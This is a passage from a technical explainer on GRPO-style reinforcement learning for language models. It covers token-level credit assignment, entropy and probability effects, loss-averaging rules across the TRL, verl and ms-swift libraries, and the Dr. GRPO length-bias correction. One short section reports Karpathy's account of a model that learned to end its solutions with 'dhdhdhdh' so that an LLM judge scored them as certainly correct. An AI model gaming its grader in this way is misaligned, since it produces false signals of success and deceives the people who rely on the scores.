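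Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs*, extend this to the inside of the network. For an advantage of 1, the logit gradient's entry is $1-\pi$ for the sampled token and minus the token's own probability for every other token in the vocabulary. Those other probabilities add up to $1-\pi$, so the gradient's length lies between about $1-\pi$ and $\sqrt2\,(1-\pi)$. They assume limits on how much each layer can stretch or shrink the gradient as it passes back, which gives upper and lower bounds proportional to $1-\pi$ at every layer.

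The bounds can be loose. If each of 20 layers multiplies the gradient by something between 0.9 and 1.1, the upper bound is more than 50 times the lower one. The measurements are better evidence than the theorem. Yang and colleagues sorted tokens into four bands by probability while training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on logic puzzles about truth-tellers and liars. They found that the size of the gradient over all the model's parameters was roughly proportional to $1-\pi$.

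They then updated the model using only the tokens with a probability below 0.25. The resulting changes in probability closely matched those from an update on all tokens. Tokens with a probability above 0.75, which this update left out, moved more than they did when the model trained on them alone. In a full update, slightly under half of the tokens above 0.75 in positively rewarded responses actually became more probable. Every one of those tokens had an upward push of its own, but the pushes from rarer tokens swamped it. (These figures are for single steps of plain gradient descent, averaged over ten batches. The optimizers used in full training runs scale each parameter's step separately.)

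*Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) measured uncertainty at each position instead of the probability of the sampled token. It used entropy, $-\sum_a\pi(a)\log\pi(a)$, which is zero when the model is certain and grows as the probability spreads over more tokens. Of more than a million tokens that Qwen3-8B wrote on AIME problems, about half had an entropy below 0.01, which in a two-way choice means a probability of about 99.9 percent for one option. A fifth had an entropy above 0.672, about that of a 60–40 choice. The most uncertain positions often held connecting words such as "wait", "however", "suppose" and "thus", and the most certain ones held word endings and pieces of code or formulas.

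The softmax, the function that turns logits into probabilities, connects the two measures. When the model samples a token, the size of the push is proportional to $1-\pi$, so rare tokens get the largest pushes. But they are seldom sampled, and the mean square of the score gradient in a two-way choice is $p(1-p)$. This is 0.24 for the 60–40 choice and about 0.0013 for the near-certain one, a ratio of nearly 200. Most tokens in a long solution are near-certain, so they contribute little signal or noise.

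Wang, Yu and colleagues tested this by training on only the 20 percent of tokens with the highest entropy. Average accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks rose from 53.7 to 54.2 percent for an 8-billion-parameter model, from 61.4 to 64.4 percent for a 14-billion one and from 66.6 to 70.7 percent for a 32-billion one. When they trained the smallest model on only the other 80 percent, performance fell substantially. They attribute the larger models' gains to better exploration. Responses also became longer at every model size, so the extra accuracy may come partly from longer reasoning.

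A later study raises a problem for the result on the smallest model. In *Not All Tokens Learn Alike*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B-Base on all tokens, on the highest-entropy fifth and on a random fifth. The averages over four benchmarks were 34.4, 34.4 and 33.7 percent respectively, with variation between runs of 0.5 to 1.1 points. The random fifth did almost as well, so the high-entropy result at this size is weak evidence about which tokens matter. A random selection includes useful tokens in their usual proportion, so with proper rescaling the average update stays the same and individual updates become noisier. The gains for larger models and the drop from training only on low-entropy tokens need a different explanation.

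Two smaller measurements from 2026 also suggest that training mostly changes uncertain positions. *What Broke & Why* (2026) compares a model before and after 200 steps of reinforcement learning at 2,048 positions in mathematics problems. The more uncertain half of the positions accounted for 99.8 percent of the change, and the most uncertain tenth for 70.3 percent. Part of this concentration is arithmetic, since the same shift in a logit changes a probability of 0.5 far more than one of 0.999. *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* (2026) compares correct and incorrect responses. The distribution of entropy among low-entropy tokens was nearly identical in the two, but incorrect responses had more high-entropy tokens. This would be expected if most near-certain tokens have little to do with the outcome, though the tokens themselves may still have differed.

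Yang and colleagues found that leaving out high-probability tokens made GRPO much worse, whereas Wang, Yu and colleagues left out low-entropy tokens without hurting performance. These findings appear to conflict, but *Which Tokens Matter?* (2026) argues that they are complementary, because entropy and probability capture different aspects of training.

The averaging argument suggests a further reason. Entropy depends only on the text so far, so a rule based on entropy makes the same choice at a position whichever token the model samples, and the pushes at the positions it keeps still cancel on average. A rule based on the sampled token's probability can keep one option and drop the other. Suppose a response has a 0.9 chance of success against a baseline of 0.6, which gives an average advantage of 0.3. If training drops tokens with probability above 0.5, it keeps "Let me think" at 0.3 and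 drops its alternative at 0.7. The phrase then gets an average push of 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.3, or +0.063, even though it has no effect on success. When the chance of success is below the baseline, the push is downwards. Neither paper tests this explanation.

Yang and colleagues' two remedies keep all the tokens. One reduces the advantage of low-probability tokens, and the other updates those tokens before the rest. On the logic puzzles, these raised a 3-billion-parameter model's performance by 35.9 and 38.5 percent relative to GRPO, but on mathematics the gains were only about one point. Reversing the update order in the second method gave worse results than plain GRPO, and training eventually collapsed.

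High entropy is also a poor guide to whether a token matters. Li, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning*, replaced tokens in correct solutions with the model's second choice, let it finish, and checked whether the answer became wrong. Ranking tokens by how much masking them changed the model's predicted answer found more of these decisive tokens than ranking them by entropy. A model may give "Okay" and "Alright" similar probabilities as an opening word, although the choice doesn't affect the answer. The $1-\pi$ factor keeps pushes small on filler tokens with high probability, but when two fillers are about equally likely, the pushes are as large as those on a choice that does affect the answer.

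### How incidental tokens can still rise

The simplest way for an incidental phrase to become common is by chance. The random pushes from successive batches do not cancel exactly, so the phrase's logit wanders. If the pushes are independent, their sum after 100 updates is typically 10 times the size of one push, while a real effect adds up to 100 times its size in one update. Useful tokens therefore pull ahead eventually, but nothing returns a useless phrase's logit to its starting value. The wandering also slows as the phrase's probability $p$ nears 0 or 1, where $p(1-p)$ is small, so a phrase that becomes nearly universal by chance can stay that way.

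Parameters that tokens share are a second route. After a small update with learning rate $\eta$, the log-probability of any token $u$ changes by approximately

$$\Delta\log\pi(u)\approx\eta\sum_{t}A_t\,\big\langle\nabla_\theta\log\pi(u),\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi(y_t)\big\rangle$$

where the sum covers every token in the batch, weighted as the averaging rule dictates, and the angle brackets measure how far two gradients point the same way. The zero average applies only to the terms from the choice that produced $u$. The terms from other tokens need not vanish. If raising a useful word such as "check" strengthens features that also favour "Let me", then "Let me" rises too. Yang and colleagues' finding that untrained tokens moved more than trained ones shows how large these side effects can be. Since the phrase costs nothing in reward, training has no reason to undo the change.

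Sharing an advantage also lets the noise from many tokens build up in the same parameters. Jang writes the variance of a response's update as one term for each token plus one for each pair, so in the worst case it grows with the square of the length. For incidental tokens, the pair terms are zero because neither the reward nor the earlier choices affect the average of a later score gradient, so the variance grows in proportion to the number of these tokens. If 1,000 free choices like the phrase all moved one parameter, the standard deviation of the noise would be about 32 times that of a single choice. The build-up is smaller in a real network because the tokens' gradients point in many different directions and most tokens have a probability near 1.

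A third route involves text that several responses have in common, which Fontana, Simoni and colleagues (2026), in *On the Hidden Objective Biases of Group-based Reinforcement Learning*, analyse. When responses begin with the same tokens, the score gradients at those positions are identical, and only the weights differ. The total push on the shared opening is the score gradient times

$$\mathcal W=\sum_{i\in S}\omega_iA_i$$

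where $S$ is the set of responses with that opening and $\omega_i$ is the weight that the algorithm gives response $i$. Suppose all eight responses to the multiplication problem open with "Okay" and six are correct. With equal weights, the sum is 6 × 0.25 − 2 × 0.75 = 0. The cancellation is exact within this one group, without any averaging over batches.

Weights that depend on length can stop the pushes on a shared token from cancelling. If the correct responses have 200 tokens, the incorrect ones have 400, and each response's weight is one divided by its length, the sum is 0.0075 − 0.00375. "Okay" gets a positive push because the correct responses happened to be shorter. Fontana and colleagues conclude that this encourages shorter outputs. But in this example both the short and the long responses open with "Okay", so raising its probability does not by itself favour either. Any push on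 length has to come from later tokens, where the responses differ.

The size of the effect depends on how certain the model is of the opening. When all eight responses share an opening, it is usually because the model gives it a probability near 1, so the $1-\pi$ factor makes the push tiny. The bias matters more for openings that are common but not nearly certain. When only some responses share an opening, equal weights do not guarantee a zero sum either. If four of the eight responses open with "Okay" and all four are correct, the total is +1 because of noise in a small sample.

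Clipping and the reuse of old responses provide a fourth route. Weighting each old sample by PPO's ratio corrects for its age, so the score gradient averages to zero under the current probabilities. Clipping then removes some samples according to the sign of their advantage. Suppose earlier updates raised the probability of "Let me think" from 0.3 to 0.4. Its ratio is 1.33, above the limit of 1.2, so correct responses with the phrase stop pushing it up while incorrect ones still push it down. Clipping changes the average push from zero to −0.058. If the probability had instead fallen to 0.2, the average push would be +0.038. Clipping thus pulls an incidental token back towards its old probability, which can mean raising it.

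Several passes over the same responses also repeat their chance imbalances, so a phrase that benefited by chance in a batch benefits again on each pass. Fontana and colleagues add that the optimizer can carry an update past the clipping limit. AdamW, the standard optimizer for this training, moves the parameters along a running average of recent gradients. If a token's gradient drops to zero at the limit, the average still contains that token's earlier gradients. A common setting keeps 90 percent of the old average at each step, so about 59 percent remains after five steps. New gradients from other tokens may reinforce or oppose the remaining effect.

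### Karpathy's objection

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy criticized shared advantages in an October 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. He described a model that attempts a math problem a hundred times and gets it right three times. In those three attempts, he said, "every single token gets upweighted", including any wrong turns the model took before finding the solution. He compared this to "sucking supervision through a straw", because a minute of work yields one number, which training spreads over everything the model wrote. A person who had solved the problem would look back and work out which parts had gone well.

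His description of a single response is accurate, at least for the push each token receives from its own sample, but it doesn't imply that training teaches wrong turns. Suppose the model takes a wrong turn 30 percent of the time, and succeeds 50 percent of the time when it does and 70 percent when it doesn't. The overall success rate is 64 percent. Each success that includes the wrong turn pushes the turn's logit up by 0.36 × 0.7, or 0.25. Each failure that includes it pushes the logit down by 0.45, and the two are equally common. Averaged over all responses, including those that avoid the turn, the push is 0.3 × 0.7 × (0.5 − 0.7), or −0.042, so training makes the wrong turn less likely even though it rewards every successful response that contains it.

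The sum also reinforces recovery from mistakes. After a wrong turn, a token such as "wait" that leads the model back to a correct path raises the chance of success, so its average push is positive. If a detour is incidental, wasting time without affecting the final answer, an outcome reward neither encourages nor discourages it on average.

Karpathy's complaint was largely about noise, and he was right about that. In a batch of 16 responses, the update to the wrong turn in this example would have the wrong sign roughly a quarter of the time. The problem is worse with his own figures of three successes in a hundred. Each correct response then has an advantage of 0.97 and each incorrect one −0.03, so the three successes dominate the comparison between tokens. An incidental phrase with a probability of 0.3 will appear in at least two of the three about 22 percent of the time, and the update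 will then raise its probability noticeably. Each failure that would correct the error has little weight, and it may take many more groups to cancel the effect.

The averaging argument also depends on the batch containing other responses that reached the same point and chose differently. For a wrong turn late in a long solution, there may be none. Cancellation then depends on similar mistakes in other problems, and it fails if the network doesn't represent them similarly. The formula guarantees a correct average only with unlimited samples from that point.

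Patel asked why developers don't score each step instead. Karpathy replied that partial credit is hard to assign automatically, and that a language model acting as judge is easy to exploit. In one training run he described, the rewards suddenly became perfect because the model had learned to end its solutions with "dhdhdhdh", which the judge rated as certainly correct.

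## Four ways to average the token losses

### The advantage and the weight

Before the training software can update the model, it has to combine the results for all the tokens in a batch into one number. It computes a loss for each token, which is PPO's clipped quantity with the sign reversed, and averages these losses. When responses differ in length, there are several ways to take that average. Each way multiplies the losses in response $i$ by a weight $w_i$, so while all the ratios equal 1, the update from one group is

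$$\hat g=\sum_{i=1}^{G}w_i\,A_i\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid x,y_{i,<t})$$

where $T_i$ is the number of tokens in response $i$. The rewards determine $A_i$, and the averaging rule determines $w_i$. Broadcasting, which copies the full advantage to every token, concerns only $A_i$.

Original GRPO averages within each response first, which puts a factor of $1/T_i$ into the weight. The product $A_i/T_i$ looks like an advantage divided among the tokens, and papers often describe it that way. In *λ-GRPO* (a different method from GRPO-λ), Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) write that GRPO lets the tokens of a long response "share one reward" and that longer responses therefore contribute disproportionately to the update. But the factor of $1/T_i$ gives every response the same total weight, and their own formula for GRPO gives each token of a longer response less weight.

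Choosing another averaging rule removes the factor of $1/T_i$ but leaves the advantages unchanged. In verl, the open-source library used for the *DAPO* run, one function computes a response's advantage and copies it to every token, and a separate function combines the token losses according to the rule the user selects.

### The four rules

Let $\phi_{i,t}$ be PPO's clipped quantity for token $t$ of response $i$. Sequence averaging, the rule in the original GRPO, takes the mean over the tokens of each response and then the mean over responses:

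$$\mathcal J_{\text{seq}}=\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac1{T_i}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}\phi_{i,t}$$

Token averaging, which *DAPO* adopted, adds up all the tokens in the group and divides once by their number:

$$\mathcal J_{\text{token}}=\frac{1}{\sum_{j}T_j}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}\phi_{i,t}$$

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, proposed Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO Done Right". It replaces the token count with a constant $L$ that stays the same throughout training, such as the maximum number of tokens a response may have:

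$$\mathcal J_{\text{const}}=\frac{1}{GL}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}\phi_{i,t}$$

The fourth rule averages correct and incorrect responses separately. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Balanced Aggregation*, take a token average over the $k$ correct responses and another over the $G-k$ incorrect ones, and then combine the two in proportion to the number of responses on each side:

$$\mathcal J_{\text{sep}}=\frac kG\cdot\frac1{N_+}\sum_{i\in S_+}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}\phi_{i,t}+\frac{G-k}{G}\cdot\frac1{N_-}\sum_{i\in S_-}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}\phi_{i,t}$$

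Here $S_+$ and $S_-$ are the sets of correct and incorrect responses, and $N_+$ and $N_-$ are their total token counts.

The formulas look more different than they are. In all four, a token's weight is 1 divided by the number of responses times some length:

$$w_i=\frac{1}{G\,\ell_i}$$

$\ell_i$ is the response's own length in sequence averaging, the mean length of the group in token averaging, the mean length of the responses on the same side in separate averaging, and $L$ with the constant divisor.

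Huang and colleagues chose the proportions $k/G$ and $(G-k)/G$ so that the correct and incorrect sides balance. In a group with six correct responses out of eight, the normalised advantages are about 0.58 and −1.73. Multiplying them by 6/8 and 2/8 gives 0.43 and −0.43. Sequence averaging also balances the two sides, but it weights each response within a side equally, whereas separate averaging weights each token within a side equally.

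Rewards from a reward model can take many values, so responses on the same side can have different advantages. Huang and colleagues therefore replace the count of responses on each side with the sum of their absolute advantages, and weight each response's length by its absolute advantage. A token's weight is still 1 divided by the product of $G$ and an average length, but responses with larger absolute advantages count for more in that average. The two sides still balance because the advantages in a group add up to zero.

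### One group under all four rules

Take a group of four. The two correct responses have 100 and 300 tokens, and the two incorrect ones have 200 and 1,000. The rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, so after division by the standard deviation the advantages are 1 and −1. With $L$ set to 1,000, each token has the following weight:

| Rule | Correct, 100 tokens | Correct, 300 tokens | Incorrect, 200 tokens | Incorrect, 1,000 tokens |
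|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence averaging | 0.0025 | 0.00083 | 0.00125 | 0.00025 |
| Token averaging | 0.000625 | 0.000625 | 0.000625 | 0.000625 |
| Constant divisor | 0.00025 | 0.00025 | 0.00025 | 0.00025 |
| Separate averaging | 0.00125 | 0.00125 | 0.00042 | 0.00042 |

Multiplying by the number of tokens gives the total weight of each response:

| Rule | Correct, 100 tokens | Correct, 300 tokens | Incorrect, 200 tokens | Incorrect, 1,000 tokens | All correct | All incorrect |
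|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence averaging | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Token averaging | 0.0625 | 0.1875 | 0.125 | 0.625 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Constant divisor | 0.025 | 0.075 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Separate averaging | 0.125 | 0.375 | 0.083 | 0.417 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Under sequence averaging, a token in the short correct response has ten times the weight of a token in the long incorrect one, although their advantages are the same size. Token averaging gives every token the same weight, but the incorrect side then has three times the total weight because it has three times as many tokens. Huang and colleagues call this sign-length coupling. The constant divisor produces the same three-to-one ratio. Separate averaging makes the total weights of the two sides equal, but it gives a token in a correct response three times the weight of one in an incorrect response.

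Dr. GRPO also drops the division by the standard deviation, so its advantages for this group are 0.5 for correct responses and −0.5 for incorrect ones. Multiplying these by the token weight gives 0.000125 and −0.000125 per token.

These weights directly affect incidental tokens. If all four responses open with "Okay", the push on that shared token is again proportional to the sum of weight times advantage. This sum is zero under token averaging and the constant divisor. It is +0.0018 under sequence averaging and +0.0017 under separate averaging, because the correct responses in this group are shorter. If the correct responses had been longer, both sums would have been negative. No rule can give the two sides equal weight and also give every token equal weight when the average lengths of the two sides differ.

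Tokens the model was already nearly certain of contribute little to an update, so the totals in the second table don't measure the update's size. For example, a 1,000-token response that repeats one phrase for 800 tokens may change the model less than its total weight suggests.

### Why the constant divisor is not token averaging

Within the example group, the constant divisor and token averaging differ only by a factor of 2.5, which is 1,000 divided by the group's mean length of 400. Some papers therefore treat them as one rule. Wang, Zhao and colleagues leave Dr. GRPO out of their comparison because, they say, it differs from *DAPO*'s rule only by a factor that is constant within the group. Huang and colleagues list token averaging as the rule for both *DAPO* and Dr. GRPO. But *GRPO Trainer*, Hugging Face's documentation for its TRL training library, gives them separate formulas and describes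 only the constant divisor as fully removing length bias.

For a single group with given advantages, the two rules differ only by a constant factor, so the papers that merge them are right. But training uses many groups, and this factor changes from group to group. Suppose a second prompt in the batch gets four responses of 100 tokens each. *DAPO*'s published formula divides by each group's own token count, so a token in the second group has four times the weight of a token in the first. With the constant divisor, both tokens have the same weight.

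Libraries usually divide by the number of tokens in the whole batch instead. Here that number is 2,000, so every token in either group has a weight of 0.0005. The first prompt has 1,600 of those tokens, so it gets 80 percent of the total weight, compared with 50 percent under the published formula.

Dividing by the token count of the whole batch removes the difference between groups, but the count still varies between updates. If the responses in the next batch are twice as long, token averaging halves each token's weight and keeps the total weight at 1. The constant divisor keeps each token's weight the same and lets the total double. The value of the constant matters much less than keeping it fixed, because AdamW divides each step by a running measure of the gradient's size, so using 2,000 instead of 1,000 in every batch mostly cancels out. Liu and colleagues say that other constants also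 work, though they change the size of the gradient.

The token count is also random, since it depends on which responses the model samples. A token that tends to lead to a longer response raises the count, which lowers the weight of every token whose loss is divided by it, including its own. Dividing by a token count therefore does not guarantee, as dividing by a constant does, that the pushes on an incidental token cancel on average. However, one response makes very little difference to a count taken over a batch of thousands.

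### Masks and the masked mean

The software stores the token losses of a batch in a rectangular array with one row per response, and it fills the empty cells after shorter responses with padding. A second array of the same shape, the mask, has a 1 for each real token and a 0 for each padding cell. If the array for the example group is 1,000 cells wide, 1,600 of its 4,000 cells hold real tokens.

The usual operation on this array is a masked mean, which multiplies the losses by the mask, adds them up and divides by the sum of the mask. Sequence averaging takes the masked mean of each row and then averages the rows. Token averaging takes one masked mean over the whole array. Dr. GRPO changes one line, replacing the sum of the mask with a constant. Dividing by all 4,000 cells, including padding, would have the same effect if the array had the same width in every batch.

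In March 2025, Liu and colleagues examined the PPO code of five open-source projects, including TRL and verl, and reported that all five divided the loss by response length. PPO's objective, as they write it, does not include this division. They suspect the habit came from pretraining, where developers pack text into contexts of a fixed length, so dividing by that length is harmless. In reinforcement learning, response lengths vary, so the division makes each token's weight depend on the length of its response.

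A mask can also leave out real tokens. *DAPO* tested a filter that excludes from the loss any response cut off at the length limit. With a limit of 1,000 tokens, the filter would remove the long incorrect response in the example. Token averaging would then divide by 600 tokens instead of 1,600, raising the weight of each remaining token from 0.000625 to 0.00167. The correct side's total weight would rise from a third of the incorrect side's to twice it. With the constant divisor, the remaining tokens would keep their weight of 0.00025, provided the software still divided by four responses rather than three.

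### Option names and defaults

Three widely used libraries are TRL, verl and ms-swift, which comes from Alibaba's ModelScope platform. They offer these rules under the following names:

| Rule | TRL (`loss_type`) | verl (`loss_agg_mode`) | ms-swift (`loss_type`) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence averaging | `grpo` | `seq-mean-token-mean` | `grpo` |
| Token averaging over the whole batch | `dapo` (default) | `token-mean` (default) | `dapo` |
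| Token averaging over the local batch | `bnpo` | no separate name | `bnpo` |
| Constant divisor | `dr_grpo` | `seq-mean-token-sum-norm` | `dr_grpo` |
| Separate averaging | not listed | not listed | not listed |

swift's *Loss Types* describes `grpo` as the standard loss function but does not name a default. The library verl has a further option, `seq-mean-token-sum`, which adds up the tokens of each response and averages over responses without dividing by any length. This matches Dr. GRPO's objective as Liu and colleagues write it, where the constant appears only in the code.

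A developer who runs "GRPO" in TRL or verl with the default settings does not get the original GRPO's averaging rule. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* sets `loss_type="grpo"` in its recipe for the original method. *Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO)*, from the verl-derived project nano-verl, explains that verl's GRPO example scripts use token averaging because the original rule may be unstable with long reasoning. When a paper reports a result for GRPO, readers therefore need to check which averaging rule it used. The name "DAPO" can mislead too, because Wang, Zhao and colleagues use it for a baseline that is GRPO with token averaging and none of *DAPO*'s other changes.

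Choosing the constant divisor does not by itself produce Dr. GRPO. TRL still divides advantages by the group's standard deviation unless the user sets `scale_rewards=False`, and verl does so unless the user turns off `norm_adv_by_std_in_grpo`. With only the averaging rule changed, the example group keeps advantages close to 1 and −1. (In verl they are about 0.87 and −0.87, because its standard GRPO function divides by $G-1$ instead of $G$ when it computes the standard deviation.)

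TRL recommends setting the constant to the maximum response length. If the user sets no constant, verl uses the width of the mask array, which stays the same only if the software pads every batch to the same width. verl's *Trainer Interface* therefore recommends setting a fixed value.

### How splitting a batch changes the weights

A batch of long responses rarely fits into one processor's memory, so the software splits it among parallel processes. Each process may split its share again into micro-batches, which it handles one after another. The software adds up or averages the gradients from all the pieces and then updates the model once. Splitting the batch is harmless only if every piece uses the same denominator.

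Suppose a developer selects token averaging, and the code processes the four responses in two micro-batches, with the correct pair in one and the incorrect pair in the other. The code divides each micro-batch's summed loss by that micro-batch's token count, then averages the two results. A token in a correct response gets a weight of ½ × 1/400, or 0.00125, and a token in an incorrect one gets ½ × 1/1,200, or 0.00042, the same weights as in separate averaging. If limited memory forces each response into its own micro-batch, the weights are those of sequence averaging, which reintroduces the length bias the developer meant to avoid.

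Most splits give weights that match none of the four rules. For example, grouping the 100-token response with the 200-token one, and the 300-token response with the 1,000-token one, gives each token a weight of 0.00167 in the first group and 0.00038 in the second. The incorrect responses then have about 2.5 times the total weight of the correct ones, instead of three times. A developer might cause any of these changes just by moving to a machine with less memory.

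The fix is to count the tokens in the whole batch first and divide each piece's summed loss by that total. NVIDIA's *Loss functions in NeMo RL*, the documentation for another training library, uses an example with 10 real tokens in one micro-batch and 6 in another. Dividing both sums by 16 gives every token a weight of 0.0625, whereas dividing each by its own count and then averaging would give tokens weights of 0.05 in the first and 0.083 in the second. In verl, the averaging function takes the whole batch's token count as an input and stops with an error if several processes are running and the count is missing. It then multiplies the loss by the number of processes, because the software divides by that number when it averages their gradients. If only one process is running and the count is missing, the function uses the number of tokens in the local array.

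In ms-swift, the `bnpo` option divides by the number of tokens in the local batch, and `dapo` divides by the number of tokens across all processes. Mintlify's *grpo trainer*, a third-party copy of TRL's documentation, describes TRL's `dapo` option as dividing by the number of active tokens in the batch.

Sequence averaging and the constant divisor avoid the problem as long as every piece contains the same number of responses. But software often fills micro-batches by token count, to use memory evenly. Suppose the three shorter responses in the example share one micro-batch and the 1,000-token response is alone in another. Under sequence averaging, taking the mean of the two micro-batch results gives the long response half of the total weight instead of a quarter. To prevent this, the software has to divide by the number of responses in the whole batch. Separate averaging needs the most preparation,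 because the software has to count the tokens in the correct and incorrect responses of every group before it splits the batch.

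## The length bias in GRPO and the Dr. GRPO correction

Under sequence averaging, the rule in the original GRPO, each token has less weight in a longer response. Liu and colleagues argued in March 2025 that this biases training in two ways. When responses are correct, each token of a short one gets a larger boost than each token of a long one, which pushes the model towards brief correct answers. The penalty on each token of an incorrect response also shrinks with length, which pushes the model towards long answers when it is wrong.

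Liu and colleagues suggested that the length bias from GRPO's averaging rule may partly explain why DeepSeek-R1-Zero wrote longer and longer responses as training went on. DeepSeek trained this model by reinforcement learning without supervised fine-tuning first, and many people took the longer responses as a sign that it was learning to reflect and check its work. Liu and colleagues' correction, Dr. GRPO, divides by a constant instead of the response length and stops dividing advantages by the group's standard deviation.

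### A token that changes only the length

Take a token that leaves the chance of success at $p$, and suppose the baseline is exactly $p$. A response containing the token is correct with probability $p$ and then has an advantage of $1-p$. Otherwise it has an advantage of $-p$. Sequence averaging divides each advantage by the response's length, so the average weighted advantage of the token is

$$p(1-p)\,m_+-(1-p)\,p\,m_-=p(1-p)\,(m_+-m_-)$$

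where $m_+$ is the mean of 1/length among correct responses that contain the token and $m_-$ is the same mean among incorrect ones. If the model chooses between this token and one alternative, the average push on the token's logit is $\pi(1-\pi)$ times the difference between the two tokens' values, where $\pi$ is the token's probability.

Suppose $p$ is 0.5 and every response has 100 tokens if the model picks the alternative. The alternative then has a value of zero. The token's own value depends on which responses it stretches:

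| Effect of the token | $m_+$ | $m_-$ | Value, sequence averaging | Value, constant divisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| Stretches incorrect responses to 400 tokens | 0.01 | 0.0025 | +0.0019 | 0 |
| Stretches correct responses to 400 tokens | 0.0025 | 0.01 | −0.0019 | 0 |
| Stretches both to 400 tokens | 0.0025 | 0.0025 | 0 | 0 |

A token that lengthens only the failed responses becomes more likely, although it doesn't improve accuracy. The update favors it as strongly as a token that raises the chance of success by 19 percentage points and leaves every response at 100 tokens. With a constant divisor, $m_+$ and $m_-$ are both $1/L$, so the value is zero regardless of how the token affects length.

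The bias can outweigh a loss of accuracy. Suppose the token is rare, so that the baseline stays at 0.5, and that it cuts the chance of success to 0.3 and lengthens failed responses to 400 tokens. Its value is 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.01 − 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.0025, or about +0.0006. Sequence averaging therefore reinforces this harmful token, and would do so at any chance of success above 0.2.

The same calculation explains why a token might lengthen only the failures. After the false claim that 17 × 20 is 320, the chance of success is 0.1 and the baseline is 0.75, so the average advantage is −0.65. If the response ends at 100 tokens in total, the average weighted advantage per token is −0.0065. If it continues to 400, the average is −0.0016. Training therefore favours rambling once a response has gone wrong. After a good start, with a chance of success of 0.95, the average advantage is +0.2 and training favours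 finishing quickly. A baseline that matched the true chance of success at each point would remove this effect, as long as length and success were unrelated from there on.

But when incorrect responses are already longer than correct ones, sequence averaging discourages a general habit of writing more. Suppose incorrect responses have 200 tokens and correct ones 100, and a token at the start of the response doubles both. The value is 0.25 × (0.01 − 0.005), or 0.00125, without the token and half that with it, so the token becomes less likely. Whether average length rises or falls depends on how much the model can lengthen its incorrect responses separately from its correct ones.

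Average lengths also don't reliably indicate the size of the bias, because $m_+$ and $m_-$ are means of 1/length, in which short responses count most. For example, two responses of 100 and 900 tokens have a mean length of 500, but their mean 1/length is 1/180, the same as if both were 180 tokens long.

### Dividing by the standard deviation

The other correction concerns the weight of different questions. Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025), in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, give a formula for GRPO's advantages when rewards are 0 or 1. If $k$ of $N$ responses are correct, then

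$$A=\begin{cases}\sqrt{(N-k)/k} & \text{if correct}\\[2pt] -\sqrt{k/(N-k)} & \text{if incorrect}\end{cases}$$

Compare a question that the model solves in 8 of 16 attempts with one that it solves only once in 16:

| | 8 of 16 correct | 1 of 16 correct |
|---|---|---|
| Correct response, no division | 0.5 | 0.94 |
| Incorrect response, no division | −0.5 | −0.06 |
| Correct response, after division | 1 | 3.87 |
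| Incorrect response, after division | −1 | −0.26 |
| Sum of absolute advantages, no division | 8 | 1.9 |
| Sum of absolute advantages, after division | 16 | 7.7 |

The standard deviation is 0.5 for the even question and 0.24 for the hard one, so the division doubles the advantages of the even question and roughly quadruples those of the hard one. In a batch of only these two questions, the hard one's share of the total weight would rise from 19 to 33 percent, still less than the even question's share. A question solved 15 times out of 16 would gain as much as the hard one. Liu and colleagues call this a difficulty bias, because questions that are nearly always or nearly never solved count for more than they would in the plain policy gradient.

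Calling this a bias assumes that the goal is to maximise the average success rate. With large groups, dividing by the standard deviation multiplies each question's gradient by $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which gives the gradient of $2\arcsin\sqrt p$ instead of $p$. This function also rises with $p$, so training still aims at more correct answers on every question. But an improvement from 6 to 7 percent on a hard question counts for about twice as much as one from 50 to 51 percent, which a developer might reasonably want.

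For incidental tokens that don't affect response length, dividing by the standard deviation changes only the noise in the updates, and the average update stays at zero. In the hard question, every token of the one correct response, including the filler, gets an advantage of 3.87.

### What the experiments compared

To test Dr. GRPO, Liu and colleagues trained the base model Qwen2.5-1.5B on MATH, a dataset of competition problems. They used the R1 template, a prompt that tells the model to reason between two markers before giving its answer. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. During training, they evaluated the model on five benchmarks: AIME 2024, AMC, MATH500, Minerva Math and OlympiadBench.

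With both algorithms, responses grew longer as the reward rose. Once the reward began to level off, they kept growing under GRPO but stopped under Dr. GRPO. On the benchmarks, incorrect responses were substantially shorter with Dr. GRPO. In a second comparison, which used Meta's Llama-3.2-3B, accuracy and length rose together under GRPO, and Dr. GRPO largely prevented the increase in length.

Both comparisons appear only as curves, without a table of lengths or accuracies. Of the models they trained, Liu and colleagues print scores only for those that used Dr. GRPO. Their 7-billion-parameter model averaged 51.4 percent on the five benchmarks, up from 38.2 percent with its best prompt before training. Without a matching GRPO run, we can't tell how much of that gain, if any, came from the correction.

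The comparisons also change two things at once, because Dr. GRPO drops both divisions. Based on the derivation, the length division is the more likely cause of long incorrect responses. But reducing the weight of hard questions could also shorten responses, because hard questions tend to get long responses.

The Dr. GRPO paper's audit of PPO code covered TRL, verl, OpenRLHF, SimpleRL-Zero and Open-Reasoner-Zero. The last two are attempts to reproduce R1-Zero, and in both, responses grew under PPO. But their code also divided by response length, so this growth doesn't show that responses lengthen without the bias.

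### Does the bias explain growing responses?

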